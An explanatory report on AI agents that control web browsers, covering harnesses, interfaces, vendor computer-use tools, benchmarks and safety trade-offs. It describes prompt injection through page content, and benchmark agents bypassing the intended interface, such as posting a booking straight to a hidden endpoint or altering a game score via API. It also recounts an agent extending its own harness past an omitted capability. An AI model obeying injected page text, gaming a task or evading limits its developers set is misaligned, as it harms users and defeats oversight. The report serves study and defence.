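# AI agents that control real web browsers directly, and the safety risks they raise

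## How an AI model can operate a web browser

A browser agent is an AI model that operates a web browser for a person. The person states a task in ordinary language, such as reordering a water filter, and the agent opens pages, reads them, clicks, types and submits forms until it finishes or gives up. Browser agents belong to a wider group called computer-use agents, some of which also operate desktop programs or phones. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, by Sager, Meyer and colleagues, reviews 87 computer-use agents from 2018 to 2024. The early ones mostly learned by trial and error, while later ones rely on large language models, which already have general knowledge of how web pages and software work.

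An AI model takes in text and images and puts out text, so every browser agent needs a second piece of software, called the harness, to pass it information about the page and carry out the actions it requests. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who let the company's Claude models operate a desktop, describes how the developer's application receives Claude's request, translates it into an action, captures the result and returns it to Claude. OpenAI cautions developers that a call marked "completed" means only that the model has finished writing the request, and that the click has not happened yet. This step between request and action is useful for safety, because ordinary, predictable software in the harness can refuse any action the model requests.

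### The loop

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, describe the cycle that browser agents share. The agent observes the current page, chooses an action in light of the task, applies the action to the live page and observes again. It stops when it has completed the task, when it can make no more progress, or when it decides to stop. Sager and colleagues write the choice of action as

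$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, i, h_t)$$

Here *i* is the user's instruction, *o* is what the agent observes at step *t*, and *h* is its record of earlier observations and actions. The policy π, which in a modern agent is the language model, gives each possible action a probability, and the agent draws its next action *a* from that distribution. The observation is always partial: a screenshot leaves out whatever lies outside the window, and a text list leaves out colours and pictures. The user's instruction and the page's content are both inputs to the same model. Many of the problems with browser agents arise because nothing in the formula makes the model treat the instruction as an order and the page's content only as information.

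The page keeps running while the model computes. Jiang and colleagues point out that this computation can take seconds, and that browsers give outside programs no standard way to freeze a page in the meantime. The agent therefore acts on a slightly later version of the page than the one it observed.

Each pass through the loop also requires a call to the model. To reduce the number of calls, developers let the model request several actions at once, such as clicking a search box, typing text and pressing Enter. Under Anthropic's rules, the harness runs them in order and stops at the first failure, because the model planned the later actions assuming the earlier ones would work. Batching makes supervision harder because a single batch can complete a multistep action. Anthropic therefore advises that applications that ask a human to approve important steps ask before each action.

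### What the browser contains and what it protects

When a browser loads a page, it builds the Document Object Model (DOM), a tree of everything on the page, down to each button and line of text. Scripts on the page can change this tree at any moment. The page's HTML is long and full of styling details, so agents on realistic sites usually work from a shortened version.

One such version is the accessibility snapshot, a text form of the accessibility tree, which is the data that screen readers use to describe a page to blind users. Playwright is a Microsoft browser-automation tool that many agents use. Its documentation page *Snapshots* shows a to-do list as a series of short lines, each with an element's role (heading, text box, checkbox), its name and a reference such as "e5". A snapshot's quality depends on the underlying page. Sager and colleagues warn that the descriptive labels agents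 rely on are optional, and that real sites often omit them or use them inconsistently.

A selector is text that identifies a page element by its styling, its position in the tree, or its role and visible name. Playwright's *Best Practices* describes a typical failure. A programmer selects a button by its CSS class, a label that controls its appearance, and the script can no longer find the button after a designer's change alters the class.

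Programs outside the browser can reach all of this through the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP). Google's *Chrome DevTools Protocol* divides it into domains, such as DOM and Network, each with commands that a program can send to Chrome and events that Chrome sends back, all as structured text messages. According to the *Chrome DevTools Protocol Contribution Guidelines* from Chromium, the open-source project Chrome is built on, CDP was designed for Chrome's own developer tools, but most of the programs that use it now come from elsewhere. Because CDP was built for debugging, it gives these programs wide access to the browser.

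The same-origin policy restricts the reach of ordinary web pages. An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address, so a shop and a bank have different origins. The policy limits how code from one origin can interact with resources from another (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *SPIDES*). It also separates a page from its iframes, which are pages embedded within it, often supplied by another company, that hold an advertisement or a payment form. But the policy does not govern what users do. A person can copy a number from the bank's site and paste it into the shop's, and so can an agent acting as the user.

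After a person signs in to a site, the browser keeps a token, usually a cookie, that identifies the account on later visits. During this logged-in session, the site treats whoever uses the browser as the account holder. An agent using that browser can read the person's messages or spend their money without knowing the password.

Prompt injection is text in a page, email or file that the model obeys as if the user had written it. In an example from Zverev and colleagues, an advertisement on a shopping site makes the agent buy something with the user's saved payment method. The attack needs no flaw in the browser. *Browser use tool*, Anthropic's guide to its tool for web pages, states that Claude sometimes follows instructions in page content that conflict with the user's. Anthropic has measured this weakness in its Claude in Chrome extension.

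### Four ways to press "Confirm order"

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a kettle if the total is less than $50. The agent has reached the checkout page, which shows a total of $48 above a button labelled "Confirm order".

In a screenshot loop, the model receives a picture of the page. It finds the button to click and sends a mouse action with a position in pixels, such as a left click at 612 across and 488 down. The harness clicks there and takes another picture. The method doesn't rely on labels in the page's code, so it also works on maps, drawing programs and other content that the browser draws as a single image.

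A script with fixed selectors doesn't need a model to choose each click, because a programmer or a model has already written the steps: open the checkout page, find the element that matches this selector, and click it. If a model takes part in the run at all, it only starts the script and receives the result. Playwright's *Locators* describes two safeguards for such scripts: the software looks up the element again before every action, and it raises an error instead of clicking if several elements match. The script is fast and cheap because no model has to process the page, but for the same reason it cannot handle anything its writer did not foresee.

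A model can operate a browser through tool calls, which are requests to run predefined functions that the harness offers. For example, the model receives a snapshot that includes the line `button "Confirm order" [ref=e12]`. It sends a click call with e12 as the target, and the harness looks up e12 in its own list of elements and clicks the matching one. Anthropic's browser tool has 27 functions by default, including navigating, clicking, typing, reading the page and taking a screenshot. If the harness can list every permissible action in advance, a decision model, which scores a given list of options and writes no text, can choose one instead.

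Under direct control, the model sends browser commands or program code, with few or no predefined functions in between. For the kettle, it might write a few lines that find a button named "Confirm order", read the total beside it and click only if the total is below $50. The model then receives the code's output, which may be text, an error message or a picture. OpenAI notes that one such call can combine actions, loops and conditional logic. Making the same purchase through separate tool calls could take several exchanges between model and browser. Browser Harness, from the company Browser Use, goes furthest by giving the model direct access to CDP.

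The differences show when the page changes:

| Interface | The button moves | The site renames it "Place order" | The button sits in an embedded frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot and coordinates | A click planned from the old picture lands on whatever now occupies that spot | The model reads the new label in the next picture | The frame appears in the picture like everything else |
| Fixed selector | No effect, unless the address depends on the button's place in the DOM | An address by visible name fails; an address by CSS class may still work | The script fails unless its writer specified the frame |
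| Tool call with a reference | The reference still leads to the button, unless the page has rebuilt that part of the DOM | The model reads the new name in the next snapshot | Depends on whether the snapshot covers the frame |
| Direct control | Depends on how the code finds the button | A search for the old name finds nothing, and the model can write new code | CDP can connect to the frame separately |

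Playwright gives elements inside frames their own references, with a prefix for the frame, so "f1e12" is an element in the first frame. Anthropic warns that elements inside frames from another origin often have no useful entry in the accessibility tree, and that Claude then uses a screenshot and coordinates instead. Code that runs inside a shop's page is subject to the same-origin policy and cannot read a payment frame from another company. CDP works from outside the page, and Gregor Zunic's *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Harnesses* lists the ability to attach to such a frame directly as one of its advantages. Zunic is a co-founder of Browser Use and has a product to promote, but his technical point is correct. An agent with CDP access can therefore get past a barrier between two companies' content that restricts the pages themselves.

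For safety, the most important difference is whether a failure produces an error or goes unnoticed. If the checkout page rebuilds itself and e12 no longer exists, Playwright returns an error and suggests a new snapshot, and the agent loses a few seconds. If an advertisement slides in above the button after a screenshot, the agent clicks the wrong thing and the harness reports no problem. Jiang and colleagues observe that an overlay or a change in an element's visibility can disturb element-based clicks too. Anthropic tells developers not to renumber references while a page stays open, because the model may still use an old number that now belongs to another element. Selectors that rely on order, such as "the third button", can also pick the wrong element, and Playwright cautions against them.

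An agent can click the right button and still act on outdated information, whether it locates the button by coordinates, selector or reference. Jiang and colleagues describe a case in which an agent decides to confirm a purchase based on the displayed price, and the price then refreshes while the confirmation button stays the same. Code that reads the total immediately before clicking leaves much less time for such a change, but only if the model included that check.

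Researchers and companies disagree on which interface to prefer. Sager and colleagues found that most of the agents they reviewed acted through direct access to page elements, but they recommend screenshots with mouse and keyboard for general-purpose agents because sites look more alike on screen than in code. On Mind2Web, a benchmark that uses realistic websites, they report success rates below 10% for agents that read text and up to 38% for agents that used large vision models. These agents differed in their models as well as their inputs, and all were built in 2024 or earlier.

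Current product guidance points the other way. Anthropic advises developers to prefer references wherever a page has a usable accessibility tree, partly because reading the tree often costs less than processing a screenshot. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model work by writing code, with structured mouse and keyboard actions as an alternative. Neither company's guidance includes a comparison that would settle the matter. But the guidance covers much newer models than the survey does, and it is probably the better guide for web pages, as opposed to desktop programs.

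### Most agents mix the methods

Most products combine several of the four interfaces. Playwright's server for AI models has a function for clicking an element by reference, an optional one for clicking at coordinates, and another for running code, whose name includes the word "unsafe". An agent that controls the browser directly through code may still use screenshots. OpenAI's sample for code execution on a desktop includes instructions to inspect a screenshot first and use coordinates from it, and the model then clicks by running a line of Python. A copy of the instructions for Browser Use's *browser-harness* has the model find an element in the accessibility tree, calculate the centre of its box and click there.

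An agent that clicks by coordinates can still have direct control. Direct control differs from other methods in that nobody has fixed the list of possible operations in advance. Even a fixed list limits an agent less than one might expect because, as Zverev and colleagues note, the same click function may follow a link or delete an account. The harness cannot determine the effect from the request alone, since it depends on the page's scripts and the site's servers.

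An agent that can only click is limited to the controls a page offers, but one that can run code in the page can do more. Anthropic's browser tool includes a function that runs JavaScript in the page, with access to the page's cookies and stored data. The function can also send requests to the site as the page itself would, including requests that no button on the page would send. Anthropic leaves it off by default, reasoning that it widens what a manipulated page could make Claude do.

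### Whose browser, and whose accounts

The interface an agent uses to control a browser doesn't determine whose browser it controls. Any of the four interfaces can operate either a fresh browser with no accounts in it or the one a person uses to read email and pay bills. People often confuse the choice of interface with the choice of browser, perhaps because some of the best-known products come with both already set.

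Anthropic sells tools that let Claude use either the user's own browser or a separate one. The Claude in Chrome extension works in the user's own browser, and Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists the permissions it requires, including "debugger", which lets Claude control the browser. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* announced a separate browser inside the company's desktop app. Nothing from the user's own browser is shared with it unless the user chooses to share it. OpenAI lets developers supply a browser themselves or use one that OpenAI hosts. Browser Harness can connect to the browser the user already has open, which Browser Use's *browser-harness 0.1.14* describes as "Your running Chrome, logged in as you".

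A separate browser may still end up logged in to accounts. Playwright's server keeps cookies and login state between sessions by default, so an agent that signs in to a shop on Monday may still have access on Friday. OpenAI advises developers to start from a fresh browser profile and to keep credentials out of page text and screenshots. If a task requires a logged-in session, Anthropic recommends using a dedicated account with few privileges and asking for the user's approval before the agent changes anything in the account.

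The method of control affects how quickly an agent works, what it can reach within a page and how its mistakes come to light, while the accounts in the browser largely determine how much harm a mistake or an attack can do. An agent buying a kettle with only screenshots and clicks can spend the user's money if it works in the user's own Chrome, where the shop has a card on file. In an empty profile, even an agent that can write whatever code it likes has no card to charge until someone supplies one. Anthropic considers both factors in its advice on JavaScript, which is that developers should let Claude run it only in sessions that hold no credentials, limit the sites the agent can visit, and log the code Claude writes.

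## Working from screenshots: the computer-use tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each offer developers a computer-use tool built around the screenshot loop. Anthropic's came first, as a beta in October 2024, and left beta in August 2026. Furze (2026), in *Computer Using AI is Solved*, recalls that at launch it ran only inside a virtual computer, with a few programs and a limited browser. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, a research preview that later became ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI also built a browser, Atlas, around its agent, but retired the browser in 2026 and moved its features into the ChatGPT desktop app. Google's developer guide, *Computer use*, still has examples for a preview model from October 2025, which Google now labels "legacy", alongside the newer Gemini 3 models.

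### The screenshot loop, step by step

In Google's version, the developer's application acts as the harness and first sends the model the user's request, the tool's settings and a screenshot. After each action, the application sends a new screenshot, until the model's output contains no more actions. In OpenAI's version, the application can start by sending the user's request alone, and the model's first output may then be a call for a screenshot.

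OpenAI's models can request nine actions: click, double-click, drag, move the mouse, scroll, press keys, type, wait and take a screenshot. Claude can request 17, because Anthropic lists each mouse button separately and adds finer controls, such as holding a key down. Claude can also zoom in to see part of the screen at full resolution, which makes small text legible. Gemini 3 models attach a short explanation to each action, such as "Click the search box to type the destination." These explanations make a log easier to follow, but the model writes them itself, so they are weak evidence of what the action will do.

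The companies express screen positions differently. Suppose the "Confirm order" button from the kettle example is 612 pixels across and 488 down on a screen of 1,440 by 900. Claude gives the position in pixels of the screenshot it received. Google's models use a 1,000 by 1,000 grid for any screen size, so the button is at about 425 across and 542 down, and the application converts these numbers back into pixels.

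The application also has to keep the browser open, because the conversation with the model and the state of the browser are separate. OpenAI warns that continuing a conversation does not restore a browser session or a login. The application also controls when to stop an unfinished task. Anthropic's sample program allows ten rounds and OpenAI's allows 20, which prevents a stuck agent from running up a bill.

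The model may stop without having completed the task. Anthropic reports that Claude sometimes assumes an action has succeeded without checking, and suggests telling it to take a screenshot and evaluate the result after every step. OpenAI advises developers to verify the outcome in the application itself. In one of OpenAI's samples, the model must open a parcel's details on a fictional pickup page, and the program checks that they are open before it reports success.

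### Built-in and optional safety checks

Each company adds checks to the loop, but the defaults differ. Anthropic automatically scans each screenshot for possible prompt injection using classifiers, separate models that sort content into categories. If the classifiers flag something, they steer Claude to check whether the instruction came from the user. Developers can ask Anthropic to turn this off, for example when an agent runs with no person present. Google offers a similar scan, but developers have to switch it on.

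Google also has a safety system that can classify an action as allowed, blocked or needing the user's confirmation. The classification arrives with the model's reply, and the developer's application has to enforce it. OpenAI's service can also raise safety checks during a run. Its sample programs stop when this happens, and developers who want them to continue must add a human approval step.

The remaining protections are up to the developer. OpenAI recommends using an isolated browser, limiting the agent to a list of permitted sites and actions, and getting the user's approval for purchases, destructive changes and sending data. It counts typing sensitive information into a form as sending it, which is sensible because a page's scripts can read a field before anyone presses "Submit".

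The application in OpenAI's parcel sample allows the model only to take screenshots and to left-click inside the rectangle of one particular control. It looks up that rectangle again immediately before clicking, in case the page has changed. It can find the rectangle because it has access to the page's code as well as the screenshot.

### Where the model writes code instead

OpenAI prefers GPT-6 Astra to operate computers by writing code. In the browser version of this method, the model sends JavaScript and can use Playwright's browser and page objects, so it can find a button by name instead of by position. It can also keep variables from one call to the next. As in the desktop version, the model is supposed to start from a screenshot and check the screen again after each short group of actions. The method is therefore close to direct browser control in what the model can send, but it still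 relies on screenshots for checking.

Anthropic's introductory example pairs the computer-use tool with a text editor and a command line, so Claude can do part of a task in code and part with the mouse. Google's sample application also uses Playwright, but the developer's program calls it to perform the model's clicks. The model never writes Playwright code.

### What screenshots make possible, and what they cost

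The great advantage of the screenshot loop is that it works with almost any program a person can see, including websites whose owners don't provide an API (an interface for other programs). Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* quotes Davide Locatelli, a research engineer whose agents work in healthcare and insurance systems that have no API. Before tools like these, someone had to do such work by hand or write a fragile script for each system.

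The drawback of this generality is that the model has to look at a new screenshot after every action or small group of actions. Anthropic says a screenshot uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the units of text or image data that companies bill for. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so one screenshot costs about a cent.

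But the model receives the earlier conversation again at each step. If the application keeps every screenshot, then over *n* steps with one screenshot each, the model processes

$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

pictures. For 100 steps that is 5,050 pictures, or at least five million tokens. Companies reduce the cost by charging less for input the model has recently processed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges $0.40 per million tokens of such input instead of $8, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Developers can also delete old screenshots, but Anthropic advises against this for its newest models, because it invalidates reasoning that came after the deleted picture.

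Anthropic warns that computer use may be too slow compared with a person, and suggests using it for background research and software testing. Batching speeds it up considerably. Locatelli reports that Anthropic's updated tool, which supports batching, cut the longest insurance workflow from 32 minutes to 13 and reduced the cost per task by about 30%. Anthropic chose to publish this testimonial, so other customers may have gained less.

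Clicks can also miss, sometimes because the developer's code doesn't convert coordinates correctly. Anthropic's sample code shrinks a screenshot of a 1,512 by 982 pixel screen to 88% of its size to meet an image limit. If Claude then returns a click at 612, 488 and the application doesn't scale the coordinates back up, the click lands about 80 pixels too far left and 65 too high, which is enough to hit a different button. The model can also cause misses, because small targets lose detail when the screenshot shrinks and Claude may confuse similar elements near each other.

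Models have become much better at locating elements in screenshots. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests this skill on professional software, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 92.7%, up from 76.9% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, a model that couldn't retry would get ten independent clicks in a row right less than half the time. But elements on ordinary websites are easier to find than those in the test, and an agent can notice a miss in the next screenshot and try again.

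### What the benchmarks measure

The best-known test of computer use is OSWorld, from 2024. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes it as 369 tasks on Ubuntu, Windows and macOS. The median task takes a person about two minutes. By June 2026 the leading models completed most of the tasks in a revised version, OSWorld-Verified. A table in R&D World (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 85.0% and GPT-5.5 at 78.7%.

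XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026) therefore built a much harder test, *OSWorld 2.0*, which some writers call OSWorld-V2. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. In one, the agent must file an expense claim in an old-fashioned web portal. It reads the company's guidelines, finds receipts in an email account, matches them with bank records and looks up employee details in an earlier report. A new email that changes the claim may arrive halfway through. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user before submitting.

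The test runs on real desktops with 31 imitation websites, including email, banking and team chat. Using imitations makes the results repeatable, but agents don't face the bot-blocking and redesigns of the live web. A program checks the final state of each task against an average of 27 checkpoints. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint, while strict completion requires all of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts only strict completion.

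In XLANG Lab's own runs, every model worked from screenshots and had at most 500 steps. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a partial score of 54.8% and strict completion of 20.6%, at about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% at about $25 per task. None of the models the researchers plotted completed a task that takes a person longer than 163 minutes. The researchers found that agents could mostly handle the clicking and coding, but failed because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check.

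With batching, Opus 4.8 needed about 103 turns per task in these runs instead of 190, and it completed slightly more tasks. The cost fell only from $76 to $72, so Locatelli's saving may not apply to longer and more varied work.

Newer models score much higher. Steel.dev, which sells hosted browsers for agents, collects the results:

| Model | Partial score | Strict completion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
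| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | XLANG Lab's own run |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Run by Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | Not listed | Tasks that need no internet access; best of three runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not listed | Tasks that need no internet access |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading |

The models were tested under different conditions, so it would be unwise to rank them by this table. OpenAI reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% on the tasks that need no internet access, which puts the strongest listed models from the three companies within four points of one another on that part of the test. GPT-6 Astra was also much faster than GPT-5.6 Sol, taking about 40 minutes per task compared with 75.

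Steel.dev lists no OSWorld 2.0 result for the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026. Both have scores on Agents' Last Exam, a set of more than 1,000 professional tasks from 55 fields. Agents use real software through both the screen and a command line, and graders compare the agents' output files with hidden reference answers. Newsroom America reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 above Fable 5.2, at 5% of Fable 5.2's cost. OpenAI reported a score of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra in September. If that is the baseline, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 64.5% and Fable 5.2 about 59%. Fable 5.2's result excludes nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.

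Agents' Last Exam is a weaker test of working from screenshots than OSWorld 2.0. XLANG Lab points out that only 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam name graphical software as the main tool. A model that is good with files and code can do well on it without being especially good at clicking.

### Is computer use solved?

Furze, who writes and consults on AI in education, concluded in September 2026 that computer use "has, for the most part, been solved". Furze based this on personal experience with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and on regular use of Claude in Chrome to manage a website, update course materials and handle business administration. Two months earlier, Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) had argued the opposite, citing the 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and a best result of 26.2% on Agents' Last Exam. Steelman Labs is developing a rival approach, in which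 a separate, faster model controls the mouse.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in dates and tasks. Opus 4.8, which scored 20.6%, is older than the models Furze used, and Opus 5 has since completed 31.4%. Furze's tasks are also mostly routine, and a user who knows their own website will quickly notice a mistake. "Solved, for the most part" is a fair description of that kind of work, as the 85% on OSWorld-Verified supports, but not of an hour or more of unsupervised work. Even Fable 5.1, on modified tasks, left more than half of OSWorld 2.0 incomplete, and an insurer may still reject a claim form with 26 of 27 details right.

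Steelman Labs also argues that agents score points by avoiding the graphical interface. On a hotel-booking task, GPT-5.5 ran JavaScript to read the site's code, found the internal address that accepts reservations and sent a booking there directly. On another task, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to change a game's score through the site's API instead of playing. Steelman Labs concludes that agents bypassed the intended route on most tasks. XLANG Lab's analysis supports this for GPT-5.5, which spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files, but Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between those methods and the graphical interface.

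Whether this counts against the agents depends on what the user wants. Someone who needs a hotel room may not care how the reservation reached the server. But a direct request can skip a warning or confirmation page that the site's designers put before the button, so the user never sees it. A high score on OSWorld 2.0 therefore doesn't establish that an agent can use a website the way a person does. Steelman Labs also cites WebGames, a set of simple browser tasks that require quick reactions. People succeed at them more than 95% of the time, and models lag far behind. An agent that sees only occasional still pictures is poorly suited to such tasks.

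The two sides do disagree about where progress will come from. Steelman Labs called larger models and more tokens "a dead end". The results since July count against that prediction, at least for long office tasks, because general-purpose models have kept improving on them without a separate model for the mouse. OpenAI doesn't treat the work as finished. In *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026), it announced a partnership with a maker of contract software and said its next goal was to make agents more capable and efficient with specialized programs.

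## Connecting a model directly to Chrome: Browser Harness

Browser Harness, which the company Browser Use released in April 2026, lets a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex control Chrome by writing short Python programs that send CDP commands. At launch it had about 600 lines of code. The company's earlier library, also called Browser Use, had tens of thousands, according to gregpr07 in *Show HN*, the Hacker News post that announced the harness.

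### From wrappers to raw commands

Most of the older library consisted of wrappers, functions that hide complicated browser commands behind a simple name such as click(). The wrappers relied on Playwright at first, but in August 2025 the team replaced it with its own CDP code. Sweeting explained why in *Closer to the Metal*. Playwright's Python version passes every command through an extra server process, which adds delay and occasionally hangs when a tab crashes. Sweeting counted at least ten ways for a Chrome tab to crash and estimated that Playwright handled about half of them well.

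The team responded by writing more code in the form of "watchdogs", services that each watch for one kind of problem, such as a crash or an unexpected download. The team meant to hide all of this from the model. Sweeting wrote that agents "shouldn't have to know the nuances of CDP Targets", which are the tabs, frames and other parts of the browser that a program can connect to.

But new special cases kept appearing. gregpr07 gives the example of a file dialog that Chrome opens outside the page. An agent with only page functions can't close it and gets stuck. The developers can write code that prevents the dialog or give the model another function to handle it, but then they have to do the same for the next case.

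In January 2026, Zunic's *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Frameworks* blamed such failures on incomplete "action spaces", meaning that the actions available to an agent don't include something the task requires. Zunic recommended starting with as much capability as possible and restricting it afterwards. The April post that introduced Browser Harness quoted Sweeting's conclusion about CDP, added "Turns out we were wrong," and applied Zunic's approach to the wrappers themselves.

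Zunic argues that a model already knows how to click in Chrome, so a developer's click() function only hinders it. In training, models read a great deal of CDP code and many discussions of Chrome crashes, and companies then train them further by rewarding success on coding and computer tasks. If a tab crashes, the model can read the error, connect to a new tab and try again without a watchdog. Zunic calls this a "bitter lesson", after the view in machine-learning research that general methods with more computation beat hand-written human knowledge.

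The evidence in the post is a handful of successful tasks. In one, the agent looked up every employee's birthday in the payroll service Gusto and added them to a shared Google calendar. Zunic also offered a Mac Mini to the first person to find a task that the harness couldn't do, apart from captchas and two-factor logins. This evidence makes the idea plausible, but it doesn't show that the old wrappers would have failed on the same tasks.

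### The parts of the harness

A background process, daemon.py, keeps the CDP connection to Chrome open. helpers.py holds short functions for common operations, such as opening a tab, and at launch the agent was free to edit it. A tiny program, run.py, runs the agent's Python with those helpers already loaded. SKILL.md contains instructions for the model on how to use the other three files.

Zunic gives 220 lines for the background process, 192 for the helpers and 13 for run.py, a total of 425. A copy of the project's launch description from Browser Use puts the total at about 592 because it includes the code that starts the background process.

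To click a button, the agent writes a line of Python that calls a helper. The helper turns the call into a CDP command, the background process passes the command to Chrome, and Chrome's reply returns by the same route. If no helper exists for an action, the agent can send any CDP command by name.

The instructions also keep the harness small. A copy of them from Browser Use rules out a retry system, a session manager and a logging framework. It makes clicking at coordinates the default, because Chrome then delivers the click to whatever is at that point, even inside a frame from another company. Zunic reports that this works on Microsoft's Azure administration site, which nests many panels in frames.

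Browser Harness still has wrappers, although Zunic's post ends by advising developers to delete them. Its ordinary click also resembles that of a screenshot agent. It differs in letting the agent read and change each helper's source code, or bypass the helper. The lack of a logging framework makes supervision harder, because anyone checking exactly what the agent did has to rely mainly on the coding agent's own record of the session. By mid-2026 Browser Use had added optional browser recordings, which were off by default.

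### When a click reports success and nothing happens

According to gregpr07, the worst failures of predefined functions are silent. The model calls click(), the function returns without an error, and the model continues as if the click had worked, even though it did nothing on that site.

Suppose, in the kettle example, that the "Confirm order" button appears a second before the shop's script is ready to respond. The agent calls click() in that second. The function finds the button, sends a mouse click and returns normally. The shop never receives an order, but the model tells the user that the kettle is on its way.

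The function has sent a click, as it was written to do, but the model wrongly assumes that the click worked. Raw CDP has the same limitation, since Chrome's reply to a mouse command doesn't show whether the shop accepted the order. Browser Harness helps to a limited extent, because the model can read the click function, see how little it checks, and then inspect the page or try another method.

A model connected directly to Chrome still has to decide to check whether a click worked. The reliable way is to look for evidence of the outcome, such as an order number on the next page, and an agent with predefined functions can do that too. Clicking again without checking is dangerous because, if the first click worked and the page was just slow, the second may place a duplicate order.

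### The upload function the agent wrote for itself

In the best-known story about Browser Harness, the developers had forgotten to include a function for uploading files. In the middle of a task, the agent reached a file-upload field and found no upload function in helpers.py. It wrote one using a CDP command that attaches files to such a field, then uploaded the file. The new function increased helpers.py from 192 lines to 199. Zunic says the team learned of the addition by reading the git diff, a record of which lines in a project have changed.

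Later the agent tried to upload a 12 MB file. Each message over the CDP connection can carry only about 10 MB, so the upload failed. The agent read the error message and rewrote the upload to send the file in pieces.

The agent showed impressive ability by diagnosing two different problems and solving both without help. The first case, which gregpr07 called a "magical moment", supports the claim that a capable model can fill gaps its developers didn't foresee.

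It also shows that leaving a function out of such a harness doesn't stop the agent from doing what the function would have done. Here the user wanted the upload and the omission was an accident, but a developer might leave out uploading on purpose to keep a manipulated agent from sending private files to a website. That precaution would have failed in Browser Harness because the agent could write the function itself, so such a limit has to be somewhere the agent cannot edit.

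The developers also learned of the change only after the agent had used it. A git diff is a good record for a programmer who reads it, but it doesn't stop the agent from running bad code, and most people who want an agent to fill in forms will never open one. The new function stays in the file for later tasks, which saves work but also repeats any mistake in it.

Other researchers test an agent's proposed changes before adopting them. In *Self-Harness* (2026), an agent may edit only one file that configures its harness, and an edit is kept only if the agent does no worse on a separate set of tasks. *DarwinX* (2026) describes a similar procedure for a browser agent that writes JavaScript and sends it over CDP. There, 26 rounds of changes passed the test and 36 were reversed. Those changes were meant to improve the agent generally, which is harder than adding a missing upload function, but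 the figures suggest that an agent's edits to its own harness often don't help.

### Thirty records, one call at a time or with one script

Predefined functions also cost time and money, because the model has to process the result of one call before it makes the next. An invented example gives an idea of the scale. A user wants the phone numbers of 30 suppliers, each of which has its own page in an online directory. With separate tool calls, the agent reads the list once. For each supplier it then clicks the name, reads the page and goes back, which makes

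$$1 + 3 \times 30 = 91$$

calls. An agent that writes code might need four. It reads the list, opens one supplier's page to see where the phone number is, runs a loop that visits all 30 pages and collects the numbers, and checks a few of the results. Since the model also processes the earlier conversation again at each call, the saving in tokens can be larger still.

Most tasks aren't this repetitive. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, coding agents used Playwright's predefined functions and could not run their own JavaScript in the pages. They averaged 28 to 37 tool calls per task.

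Tool-calling agents can also reduce the number of calls. The browser agent in *Anchor* (2026) can send up to seven actions at once, which would cut the 91 calls to 13 if every batch were full. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for offering functions to AI models. Playwright's MCP server, Playwright MCP, includes a function for running code, which can reduce the number of calls further. Agents therefore differ in whether they mostly write scripts or mostly call ready-made functions, and many products allow both.

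The script can also miss things, because the model doesn't read each page. If one supplier lists a fax number first, the loop may record it as the phone number without raising an error. A model that read every page might catch the mistake. Wrong phone numbers are easy to correct, but if the task were to message each supplier, the script could send 30 wrong messages before the model received any output.

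### Tests of code-writing agents

Independent studies mostly find that agents do better when they write code, but the studies compare them with agents that use a mouse and keyboard. In *CUAWright*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that works only through terminal commands, writes code to control the browser, and can request screenshots. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites, it succeeded on 88.1% with GPT-5.4, compared with 83.4% for a screenshot agent using the same model. The difference was much larger on Odysseys, a set of 200 long browsing tasks, where the code-writing agent succeeded on 77.5% and the screenshot agent on 33.5%. On the hardest of these tasks, the rates were 69.7% and 3.7%.

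Unlike the other agent, CUAWright can also save notes and scripts in files, which helps it keep track of a long task. Lu and colleagues tested the effect of this on the desktop tasks of OSWorld 2.0, using GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent's partial score was 67.9% with files and 55.5% without them, which is below the 62.7% that the researchers list as the model's official result. At least on desktop tasks, then, some of the benefit that people attribute to writing code may come from keeping notes.

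A second study, *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested how well agents could find known faults in 102 web applications. Claude Opus 4.7 found about 43% of the faults when it wrote Playwright scripts and 33% when it used mouse and keyboard commands. Writing scripts was also faster (9.1 minutes per application, compared with 13.9) and cost less ($181 for the whole set, compared with $311).

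Hong and colleagues then also gave the script-writing agents a set of ready-made Playwright functions, such as click. Claude Opus 4.7 hardly used them, but a weaker model, GLM-5V-Turbo, used them for most of its calls. This is the best outside support for Zunic's view of what strong models prefer. It also suggests that a harness without wrappers suits models that write good browser code, while cheaper or weaker models may still need the wrappers.

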